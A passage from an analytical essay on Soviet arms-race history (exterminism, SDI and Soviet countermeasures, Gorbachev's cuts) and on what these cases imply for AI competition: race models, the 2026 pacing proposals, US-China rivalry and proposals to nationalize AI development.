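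Thompson also explains how a race changes the states in it. In the earlier example, a cautious state whose decision-makers gain *g* from building holds back only if its confidence in the rival is above (1 + *g*)/2. Suppose *g* starts at 0.2 and the state's confidence is 70%. It needs only 60%, so it holds back. Then a few years of real danger make it build, and the new laboratories, factories and security agencies raise *g* to 0.6. When the danger passes, confidence returns to 70%, but the state now needs 80%. It keeps building because its own institutions have changed, even though the rival is the same as before.

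An arms race could bring profit to a company, promotion to a designer or an excuse for a government to silence its critics. Exterminism can therefore include the profit motive without requiring it. Its practical implications also differ from those of the other explanations.

| Change | Profit explanation | Coordination explanation | Exterminism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state takes over private arms firms | Should remove the main cause | Little effect | Little effect if the new managers still gain from building |
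| Rivals can inspect each other reliably | Firms will look for ways around the limits | Can be enough if both want only safety | May fail unless the weapons institutions lose influence |
| The rival disappears | Firms will look for a new enemy to justify sales | The reason to race disappears | Institutions will look for a new enemy |

American military spending after the Cold War is a partial test of the last row. It fell from about 6% of GDP in the mid-1980s to about 3% by 2000, so the institutions that depended on it could not sustain it without a comparable enemy. That counts against the strong claim that the United States simply was a military-industrial complex. But the United States and Russia each still have thousands of nuclear weapons, decades after Russia became capitalist. Mutual distrust and the institutions left behind by the arms race can both explain this, while a conflict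 between social systems cannot easily do so. The evidence therefore favours a version of exterminism that adds institutions to the coordination explanation and gives political leaders much more room to change course than Thompson allowed in 1980.

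## Gorbachev, Star Wars and a way out of the race

In March 1983, the year that Thompson feared might be a point of no return, President Reagan proposed the Star Wars shield, which would destroy Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. From 1984 it was officially called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its researchers worked on lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of which would have to orbit the earth. It looked like the start of another round of the arms race, but by the end of 1988 the Soviet Union had agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles and had announced large troop cuts without requiring anything in return.

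### Why a shield alarmed Soviet leaders

The 1972 treaty on missile defences had kept both superpowers open to retaliation, which gave each a reason not to attack first. Even an imperfect shield could weaken that reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union had 6,000 warheads and an American shield could stop 500. The shield would hardly matter against a full Soviet attack. But if an American first strike had already destroyed all but 600 of the warheads, the shield would stop most of the retaliation. Podvig notes in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences. The study is based largely on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior official who dealt with the defence industry.

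Soviet leaders also feared that the shield could be used to attack. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, explains that a laser able to destroy a rising missile might also set fire to targets on the ground, with almost no warning. Gorbachev made this point in a letter to Reagan in June 1985. American physicists who briefed the State Department the next year agreed that such attacks were technically possible, but thought nuclear weapons would be much more effective. Reagan assured Gorbachev that SDI had no such purpose, but Gorbachev had already written that neither side could rely on the other's good intentions. This is an example of a security dilemma, because although Reagan seems to have sincerely wanted a defence, Soviet planners still had reason to worry about what the equipment could do.

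### The case for a cheap reply

The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission asked a group under Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist, to assess beam weapons. The group concluded that prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Velikhov also worked with Roald Sagdeev, who ran the main space research institute, and Andrei Kokoshin, a defence analyst, on public reports about SDI. They consulted American scientists, many of whom had similar doubts.

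Soviet scientists favoured cheaper countermeasures over a matching shield, an approach that became known as an asymmetric response. A laser has to heat one spot on a missile until the casing fails, and spinning the missile would spread that heat. Faster-burning engines would shorten the time in which the missile was easiest to hit. Lightweight decoys could travel alongside the warheads in space, where no air would slow them down. The shield's satellites would also be vulnerable, and a Soviet general proposed putting clouds of small metal balls in their path, in an article described by the Los Angeles Times in *Soviet Officer Details Ways to Defeat SDI*.

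The argument depends on how much each extra warhead or decoy costs compared with stopping it. Suppose a convincing decoy costs 1 and an interceptor costs 5. An attacker who adds 100 decoys spends 100, and the defender must spend 500 to keep up. The attacker can repeat this until the defender gives up. But if the defender's sensors can pick out the decoys, or interceptors become cheaper than decoys, the advantage passes to the defender.

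Nobody had reliable figures for these costs. Some Soviet officials said countermeasures would cost 1% or 2% as much as SDI. Velikhov claimed only that they would be twice as cost-effective, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research group, argued in *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* that computers, sensors and space launches were getting cheaper, while missiles were a mature technology with less room to improve. All of them had a case to promote. The CIA, which had no obvious reason to support Soviet claims, estimated in 1987 that a limited response would only modestly affect Soviet defence spending.

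Cheap countermeasures also make it easier to leave a race. In the earlier example, a cautious state got 1 if it held back while its rival built, so it held back only when it was more than 50% confident that the rival would do the same. Suppose countermeasures raise this worst outcome from 1 to 1.5, and let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is now worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), or 1.5 + 2.5*p*, while building is still worth 2 + *p*. The state should therefore hold back whenever *p* is above one third, a lower threshold than before because it loses less if the rival builds.

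### The programmes that industry wanted

The defence industry preferred to match the American programme. In July 1985, four months after Gorbachev became leader, the government approved two huge collections of projects, D-20 and SK-1000. Podvig found that they committed the country to research and development but not to deployment. The technology was meant to be ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a missile shield of its own. Two cheaper programmes followed in 1987.

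| Programme | Approved | Main purpose | Estimated cost, with Kontseptsiya-R as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | 1985 | Ground-based missile defences | about 20 |
| SK-1000 | 1985 | Space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons | more than 100 |
| Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") | 1987 | Missiles better able to get through a shield | no figure |
| Kontseptsiya-R | 1987 | Attacks on the shield's satellites | 1 |

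The cost figures are Soviet estimates from the time, and they exaggerate how much cheaper the asymmetric response was because SK-1000 included almost every Soviet space launcher and satellite project, even the Mir space station. Many of these projects were years old, and their managers probably hoped that a connection with SDI would make their funding more reliable, which fits what we know about the interests of the ministries and bureaus. Velikhov's group had doubted that beam weapons would work soon, but internal reports also recommended more research, which may have helped industry make its case. Politicians and officers who thought missile defences were dangerous had no alternative plan to offer in 1985.

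Skif, a project to build a laser weapon, quickly lost its political support. Work had begun in 1976, but by 1984 the designers still had no laser suitable for space. Under the 1985 decision, they were to fly a mock-up, Skif-DM, as early as 1986. They built a spacecraft 37 metres long, weighing about 80 tons, and added equipment for tracking targets and testing a laser's exhaust system. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments with this equipment, probably because they would have embarrassed Gorbachev while he was campaigning against weapons in space.

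The leadership nearly cancelled the launch too, but approved it at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 the new Energiya rocket worked well, but Skif-DM failed to reach orbit and fell into the Pacific. Podvig blames a software error and Westwick a faulty sensor. By September all work on the next spacecraft had stopped, although nobody had formally ended the project.

The Politburo had asked for countermeasures in October 1986. The resulting plans included missiles with up to ten separate second stages, which would have given the shield many more targets early in the flight. The government did not carry out the plans for getting missiles through a shield, because they were meant for use if arms talks failed or the Americans left the 1972 treaty. Podvig thinks the plans still mattered a great deal, because they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate without first stopping SDI.

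The asymmetric response was also an opportunity for the arms industry. Chelomei's old bureau, the only missile bureau without an intercontinental missile in development, proposed one called Albatros, whose warhead would glide through the atmosphere to avoid the shield. The government cancelled the missile in 1989, but the gliding vehicle flew twice in 1990. Podvig argues that if the talks had failed, new missiles and anti-satellite weapons would have made the nuclear balance less stable whether or not SDI worked. The asymmetric response therefore gave Soviet leaders a cheap way to avoid matching the Americans, but it could also have become the next stage of the race.

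### From a test halt to troop cuts

Gorbachev began looking for a way out of the arms race while his government was still approving new weapons. In August 1985, weeks after it approved D-20 and SK-1000, he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, but he extended the halt several times before Soviet tests resumed in February 1987.

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in three stages. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the plan to Marshal Akhromeev and other officers on the General Staff. The drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. If the Americans accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in tanks and troops. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than the drafters did, and his spokesman later wrote that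 it helped him trap the military into supporting deep cuts. Reagan was also serious about abolition, but most of his allies and much of his own government opposed it.

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. Gorbachev offered large cuts in long-range missiles and the removal of intermediate-range missiles from Europe, but only as part of a package that limited SDI. Reagan refused to confine SDI research to the laboratory, and they failed to agree. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that the package was mainly an attempt to kill SDI. According to the National Security Archive, notes of a Politburo meeting two weeks after the summit show that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's terms for research, but it was too late for a deal.

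Gorbachev separated the talks on intermediate-range missiles from SDI on 28 February 1987. Some accounts credit Andrei Sakharov, the hydrogen bomb designer, who had just returned from internal exile and publicly criticized the link that month. Savranskaya and Blanton give more weight to a memorandum in which Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev needed to sign a smaller treaty soon if he wanted one on long-range missiles while Reagan was still president. Westwick also doubts that Sakharov's speech ended the Soviet fear of SDI, since Soviet negotiators went on linking SDI to the talks on long-range missiles until 1989.

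The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed that December, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet total included 239 Okas, a new missile that the army had tested to only 400 kilometres but that the Americans insisted on including. Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to this in April without telling Akhromeev, whom they invited to the meeting only after they had finished discussing the Oka. The next day's newspapers made it look as if he had been there throughout.

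The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". In May a West German pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed near Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov with a more loyal man. Officers who kept objecting to the loss of the Oka faced party discipline. The military leadership gave way only shortly before the treaty was signed.

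In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000, or about 10%, and withdraw some troops and tanks from eastern Europe. He did not require American cuts in return. The Politburo had discussed the idea a month earlier, according to Chernyaev's *Anatoly Chernyaev Diary, Transcript of Politburo Conversation* (1988). Gorbachev said that the country spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States did, and that publishing the truth would ruin his foreign policy. He probably meant the share of national income, which would fit the earlier estimates of about 15% and 6%. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, warned that living standards could not rise without cuts.

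### Why Soviet leaders changed course

*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) argues that economic pressure mattered much more than earlier writers had thought. Western companies were spreading research and production across many countries, while the Soviet Union was largely shut out of this process and falling further behind. On this account, capitalism helped end the race by making it harder for a command economy to keep up.

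The troop cuts are the best evidence for this explanation, because Soviet leaders discussed their cost in private, where they had less reason to disguise their motives. Three weeks after the speech, Gorbachev told colleagues that under their plans, military spending had grown twice as fast as national income. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Politburo of the Central Committee* (1988) record him saying that they could not yet tell even the party this. Yegor Ligachev, a more conservative member, agreed that the country needed disarmament most of all.

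Economic strain explains the missile treaty less well. Destroying the Oka missiles was expensive, and Podvig found little internal discussion of moving resources to civilian use before about 1988. Economic worries did exist earlier. In January 1986, Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote that the country had to free itself from the arms race to revive. But poverty does not determine a government's policy. In 1945, with the Soviet economy in ruins, Stalin spared no expense on an atomic bomb.

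Evangelista's later book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) emphasizes ideas and the scientists, doctors and activists who carried them between countries. He argues that the centralized Soviet state made it hard for such people to reach decision-makers, but that they could have a large effect once a leader listened. Velikhov's career fits this argument. His doubts about SDI did not stop the matching programmes in 1985, but they became useful when Gorbachev wanted reasons not to fear it. The scientists gave warnings as well as reassurance, and a 1983 draft from Sagdeev and Kokoshin's study group had said that a space-based system could deliver a first strike.

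New ideas also came from inside the Soviet military. By the mid-1970s, General Staff studies had concluded that a nuclear war in Europe would leave a radioactive battlefield that armies could not cross, but Party doctrine still required official plans to end in victory. Some officers therefore already believed that nuclear war was unwinnable, and Gorbachev had to make it possible to base policy on that belief.

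Many of Reagan's supporters credit American pressure with ending the Cold War. Gerold Yonas, the first chief scientist of SDI, thought it had played some part, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. The timing does not fit a simple version of this explanation, because SDI was followed first by larger Soviet programmes and by a demand for limits on SDI that blocked agreement at Reykjavik. Podvig concludes that SDI strengthened those in Moscow who wanted to continue the race, and that the Soviet response did not add substantially to the economic burden. His evidence is good but incomplete, because Soviet cost data are unreliable and the General Staff's archives are still closed.

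The American missiles that reached Europe in 1983 are more likely than SDI to have pushed Gorbachev towards a treaty. He described the Pershing II, which could strike the western Soviet Union within minutes, as a gun to his country's head. The INF Treaty removed it, so he got something he wanted in return for the larger Soviet cuts. American pressure may have helped to produce this treaty, even if SDI made a broader one harder to reach. But American pressure cannot explain why he gave up so much more than the Americans did, or why he later cut troops without a treaty.

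The explanations are most convincing together. Economic strain gave Soviet leaders a reason to cut military spending, and a less frightening view of the United States made cuts seem safe. After meeting Reagan, Gorbachev thought an American attack much less likely than his predecessors had. In terms of the earlier example, his estimate of *p* had gone up, and the countermeasures meant that a mistake would do less harm.

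### What central control made possible

Gorbachev slowed the Soviet arms buildup while the United States was still capitalist and well armed, so a capitalist rival had not made racing unavoidable. His troop cuts also count against a strict version of the coordination explanation, because he made them without any way of binding the Americans. But the risk was limited, since a country with thousands of nuclear weapons could lose a tenth of its troops without inviting an invasion. For the missiles, Gorbachev did insist on a treaty with inspections.

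Central authority helped Gorbachev act. He could dismiss a defence minister, keep a marshal out of a meeting and threaten officers with party discipline, and no arms manufacturer could sue him or finance his opponents at an election. But the same structure had sustained the race for forty years. Kataev told American interviewers that the defence minister and a few party secretaries had decided alone to deploy the SS-20 missile, under pressure from design bureaus and factories and without expert advice. Concentrated power made a sudden change possible, but whether it happened depended heavily on who became leader.

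Gorbachev could dismiss a minister more easily than he could find and stop everything the ministries had started. The arms industry defeated several attempts by the foreign ministry to end an anti-satellite project, and the weapon entered service in 1991. Biopreparat also kept developing biological weapons in secret during these years.

The United States made large cuts while it still had private arms contractors. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of most American short-range nuclear weapons, before any treaty required it. The American nuclear stockpile roughly halved during the 1990s. As military spending fell, arms companies lost orders and many merged. The profit motive was evidently not strong enough to prevent cuts once voters and legislators saw less danger. Italian officials had told an American envoy in 1988 that the shrinking Soviet threat would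 make their own country's defence spending hard to sustain, according to the National Security Archive.

The two sets of cuts are not a fair comparison of economic systems, because Gorbachev cut first, while facing a strong rival, whereas most of the American cuts came after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Bush's advisers had been reluctant to meet Gorbachev even halfway in 1988. We can't tell whether an American president would have cut as deeply if the Soviet Union had survived, or how much contractors would have resisted.

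Some of the restraint did not last. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, and two years later Russia again tested the gliding vehicle from the Albatros project, this time in response to new American defences. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when Russia, like the United States, had private companies and no communist government.

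## What the historical cases imply for competition in AI

A common reply to people who blame capitalism for the AI race relies on Soviet history. Set out in steps, it is:

1. The Soviet Union had no private firms competing for profit.
2. It still took part in dangerous races.
3. A dangerous race therefore does not need such firms on every side.
4. The AI race has the same underlying causes as the Soviet ones.
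5. AI developers would therefore race even without the profit motive.

The first three steps are sound. The claim that a race can occur without a capitalist on any side is less certain, because the rivalries between the Soviet Union and China and between ancient kings were not much like a modern race between equals.

The claim that AI has the same causes is much weaker. Stalin ordered an atomic bomb and diverted resources from the rest of the economy to build it. In AI, companies chose the goal and investors have paid for most of the work. The potential commercial returns are also very large. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, cites a 2023 forecast that private investment in AI would approach $200 billion a year by 2025, and estimates that AI could be worth $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. The forecast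 is old and the estimates are little better than guesses, but nobody expected intercontinental missiles to have a commercial market of that size.

A nuclear weapon threatens its owner mainly because the enemy may strike back, whereas an AI system that escaped control would threaten its developer directly. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats this difference as the main reason that the race for the atomic bomb is a poor guide to competition in AI. The direct threat gives AI developers a reason for restraint that Stalin lacked, but only if they take it more seriously than Marshal Nedelin took the danger of his missile.

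Even if the causes were the same, this would show only that AI developers *could* race without the profit motive. Without it, they might have started decades later or gone much more slowly. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. We can learn a fair amount from the Soviet arms race about how superpowers behave, but much less about how companies do.

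Soviet history is therefore useful mainly for testing the claim that races need the profit motive. We need evidence and arguments about AI itself to determine whether the profit motive is enough to cause an AI race, whether it speeds one up, and whether it is the main cause of the present one.

### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model of an AI race does not specify who owns the developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and the team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

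A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all the teams choose the same safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the cut gains it ε*se*/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/*n* on average. The gain and the cost are equal when

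s = µ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. A higher µ lowers it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The risk can also rise when each team knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks. With two teams and an enmity of 1, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67%. When teams have this knowledge, adding more teams can sometimes lower the risk. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts it from 3% to about 1.3%, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

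If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. This gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a lead over China and then use part of it to work on safety. But a rival will try to close the gap, and the leader has to want to use its lead for safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would do what its makers want.

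None of these results depends on the profit motive. A team could dislike losing because it would miss out on sales or because it fears conquest, and the enmity term, *e*, would stand for either. Investors often own shares in several competing companies, which should make them care less about which one wins. Two hostile states might have an enmity close to 1. The formula depends only on the product *en*, so five companies with an enmity of 0.4 would run the same risk as two states with an enmity of 1.

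However, the model assumes a fixed number of teams, all of which must take part. As Abraham and colleagues point out, it also doesn't explain why the teams invest. Profit could be the reason there are five well-funded teams instead of one. The model therefore shows that a race to cut corners can happen without profit, but not how much profit contributes to the real race in AI.

### Companies that care only about profit

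Economists have also modelled AI companies that want only profit, to examine whether the profit motive is enough to cause a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate that is slower than the firms' full speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

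The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At risk levels in between, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. So in this model profit isn't enough to cause a race, because a firm that doesn't survive can't earn any.

As a rough example, suppose two equal firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 5% if both kept to the speed of safety research. Suppose also that racing carries the same risk of disaster every year. If that risk is above 5%, racing together is worse for both firms because the risk outweighs the extra growth. But one firm might still gain by pulling ahead alone, so a risk just over 5% may not be enough to make restraint last.

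Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its best systems for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases risk. But the teams in their model choose only once, whereas the firms here watch each other and can punish a rival that speeds up. AI companies release new systems every few months, so the model with repeated decisions seems more realistic on this point.

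The firms in this model count only their own lost profits. A disaster could harm the public far more than it harms the firm, and a firm that ignores the difference will accept risks that the public would reject. This supports Lovely's argument that companies pass the risk of extinction on to others. Governments can ignore harm to the public too, as the Soviet government did when its plutonium plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers used for drinking water.

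A bigger market could make the AI race worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a certain market size, firms race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. They also found that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. These results support the claim that markets can make a race faster and more dangerous, but they don't show by how much. A large military prize might have a similar effect on states.

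### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who think that the United States can't slow down usually describe the race with China as a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues show that this depends on the numbers. In their model, two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. AGI is worth *A* to the country that builds it first and *B* to the other. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a probability *x* of being first, where *x* is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c* for the extra risk of catastrophe. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if

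(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner and 2 to the loser, and a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating one. The left-hand side is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. If the expected harm from the shared risk is 1, both countries accelerate. If it is 3, each prefers to be cautious as long as the other is, and the problem is whether they can trust each other. These two cases correspond to the ambitious and the frightened states in the earlier table.

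In a longer version, the countries also earn something in each round until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the probability that it does not arrive in a given round. Let *H* be what a country earns per round when both are cautious, and *F* what it would earn by accelerating alone. If each country picks one policy and sticks to it, both can remain cautious only if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < H − F.

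With a shared cost of 3, the part in square brackets is −1. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, a cautious country would accelerate only if doing so earned it more than 1 extra per round. If the chance is 10%, 0.12 extra is enough, because the earnings may continue for many rounds before anyone faces the risk. Sales of today's AI products could easily provide this extra income. But Abraham and colleagues leave companies out and assume that governments direct them, so we can't use their model to test how much commercial pressure matters.

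Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of losing control if the racing state wins, and pausing carries none. The key quantity is *C*, the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. The winner's advantage, *W*, is 1 if the loser gets nothing. Uncertainty about the technology is σ, and when it is small, extra speed is more likely to decide the race.

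Putting two equally capable states into their formulas gives these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | A state pauses if its rival pauses | A state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

In the top row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, both pause even without trust. If the states are unequal, and one would win 88% of the time when both follow the same policy, then for values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the weaker state races, because racing is its only real chance to catch up.

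The model makes a pause look more attractive than a real moratorium would be, because "pause" here means slow and perfectly safe development. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence first, and if both states pause, one of them always gets it safely. A ban that might last for decades would delay the benefits, so to accept one, a state would need to fear losing control more than these thresholds suggest. Roussel and colleagues also argue that leaders are taking the risk more seriously, but much of their evidence is opinion polls, open letters and summit declarations from 2023 and 2024, which required little of governments.

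Still, both models show that a race with China need not be a prisoner's dilemma. If leaders on both sides were afraid enough of losing control, inspections and reassurance could work, as the coordination explanation predicts. It would then matter a lot whether companies with products to sell influenced what those leaders believed.

### The events of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

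This public support for pacing fits the coordination explanation well, since all these companies could prefer a slower race and still be afraid to slow down alone. It also fits the pursuit of profit. In the earlier contest model, rivals that want only profit can all gain from a slowdown that binds everyone, and critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from new competitors. We can't tell from public support which motive is stronger, because a company can offer it without yet giving up much.

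President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown that same month. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was ahead of China. On its face, this is strong evidence for rivalry between states. A president who worried only about competition among American companies could slow them all down by law without any of them losing its place to another, but a president who fears a foreign rival has a reason to refuse.

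The profit motive may be partly behind that fear. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, called for actions that would speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Rendall and colleagues write that much of the lobbying behind talk of a race with China comes from the technology industry, which has better information than the public and something to gain from exaggerating the threat. Soviet rocket designers used the American threat in the same way, so this kind of lobbying can happen without shareholders, although shareholders would benefit from it in the American case.

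American policy on computer chips is harder to explain by state rivalry. The government has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought the winner would take everything would be unlikely to let its rival buy the equipment. Nvidia's interest in sales seems a better explanation, though officials may also have hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

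The race to build AGI also seems to have started with companies. OpenAI set out to build AGI in 2015, nine years before a congressional commission recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build it first. Evangelista found the same pattern in American nuclear weapons, where new ideas usually came from below. But OpenAI began as a non-profit and added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money. Its founders evidently had reasons besides profit to want AGI, but they needed profit-seeking investors to pursue it on a large scale.

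### State plans and private developers in China

The Chinese evidence makes it look less likely that rivalry between states started the AI race. According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may be focusing on spreading AI through its economy, while the United States focuses on building the most advanced models.

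Some private Chinese developers are more ambitious. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues note that an American critic of a moratorium cited this as proof that China would race ahead. But Alibaba sells computing services, so the announcement is at least as good evidence of a profit motive as of a national plan.

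We shouldn't rely too heavily on the Chinese government's public statements, because the Soviet government hid its biological weapons. Alibaba also depends on the Communist Party's goodwill, so its plans are not entirely separate from the state's. Even if Chinese leaders are not racing now, they may start if they believe the Americans are, as happened with the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

### How to tell profit from state rivalry

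On this evidence, profit is probably the main reason companies are developing AI so fast, and rivalry with China is a major reason the American government won't slow them down. Several possible events would show whether this is right.

A collapse in private investment would be a good test of whether profit or state rivalry drives the AI race. If investors lost confidence and the government let development slow, profit would have been the main cause. If the government paid for the computers and kept up the pace, as Stalin did with uranium and steel, state rivalry would be the better explanation.

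An agreement between the United States and China with reliable inspections would help test whether fear of China drives American companies to race. If they kept rushing out new systems within its limits, that fear could not be the reason. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because the agreement might also have stopped the companies from racing each other. We would learn little from talks alone, since the 1946 talks on atomic energy did not interrupt the American or the Soviet bomb programme.

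A pause by one company is useful evidence about its motives only if the pause is expensive. A careful profit-seeker might also stop training a model, because an accident could bring lawsuits or drive away customers. A company that gave up a large amount of revenue and stayed paused while competitors took its customers would be stronger evidence against the profit explanation. If it resumed training as soon as they caught up, that would suggest it had wanted to slow down but could not keep doing so alone.

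Records of private decisions would be better evidence than any of these events, as the Politburo minutes are for Gorbachev's troop cuts. For AI, these would be board papers and government memoranda that showed whether the people who chose to speed up were worried about a competitor's next product, their investors or the Chinese government.

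## Soviet precedents in the argument over nationalizing AI development

Nationalizing AI might not slow its development, even if profit is probably the main reason companies are moving so fast. People use "nationalization" for at least three arrangements, and many who want the state to take charge want AI to arrive sooner.

| Arrangement | What the government does | Who gets the profit |
|---|---|---|
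| Full state ownership | Takes over the companies and runs them | The state |
| A single government-led project | Merges or hires the leading labs for one national programme | Usually the companies, as contractors |
| State control over private labs | Takes shares or board seats, or vetoes decisions | Private shareholders, sometimes with the state |

### Proposals based on security

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he wrote that the project need not involve literal nationalization. He expected an arrangement more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, and he thought the labs would agree more or less voluntarily to merge.

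His main reason was that he thought no private company could stop China from stealing its models. He also did not want unelected executives to command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world. And he worried that competition between American companies would push them to neglect safety, and hoped that a single project could slow down and "spend some of our lead" on it. But he wanted the project mainly so that the United States would win.

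The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX rating", which gives an order priority over other customers' orders. The companies would gain a military customer and keep their profits, so the plan offers little to anyone who wants a slower race.

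A president might be able to control AI companies without buying them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains that the Defense Production Act lets the government compel firms to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. By taking most of the advanced chips, the government could in effect ban everyone else from training the most powerful models.

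*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also cites espionage, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Outsiders can't easily check this. Even if it is true, government control might not prevent spying, since Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb while working in a secret government laboratory.

Other writers doubt that governments will take over AI development. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on steel, electricity and computers, yet governments mostly just buy them. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous rivalry Aschenbrenner predicts more likely.

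### Democratic and socialist proposals

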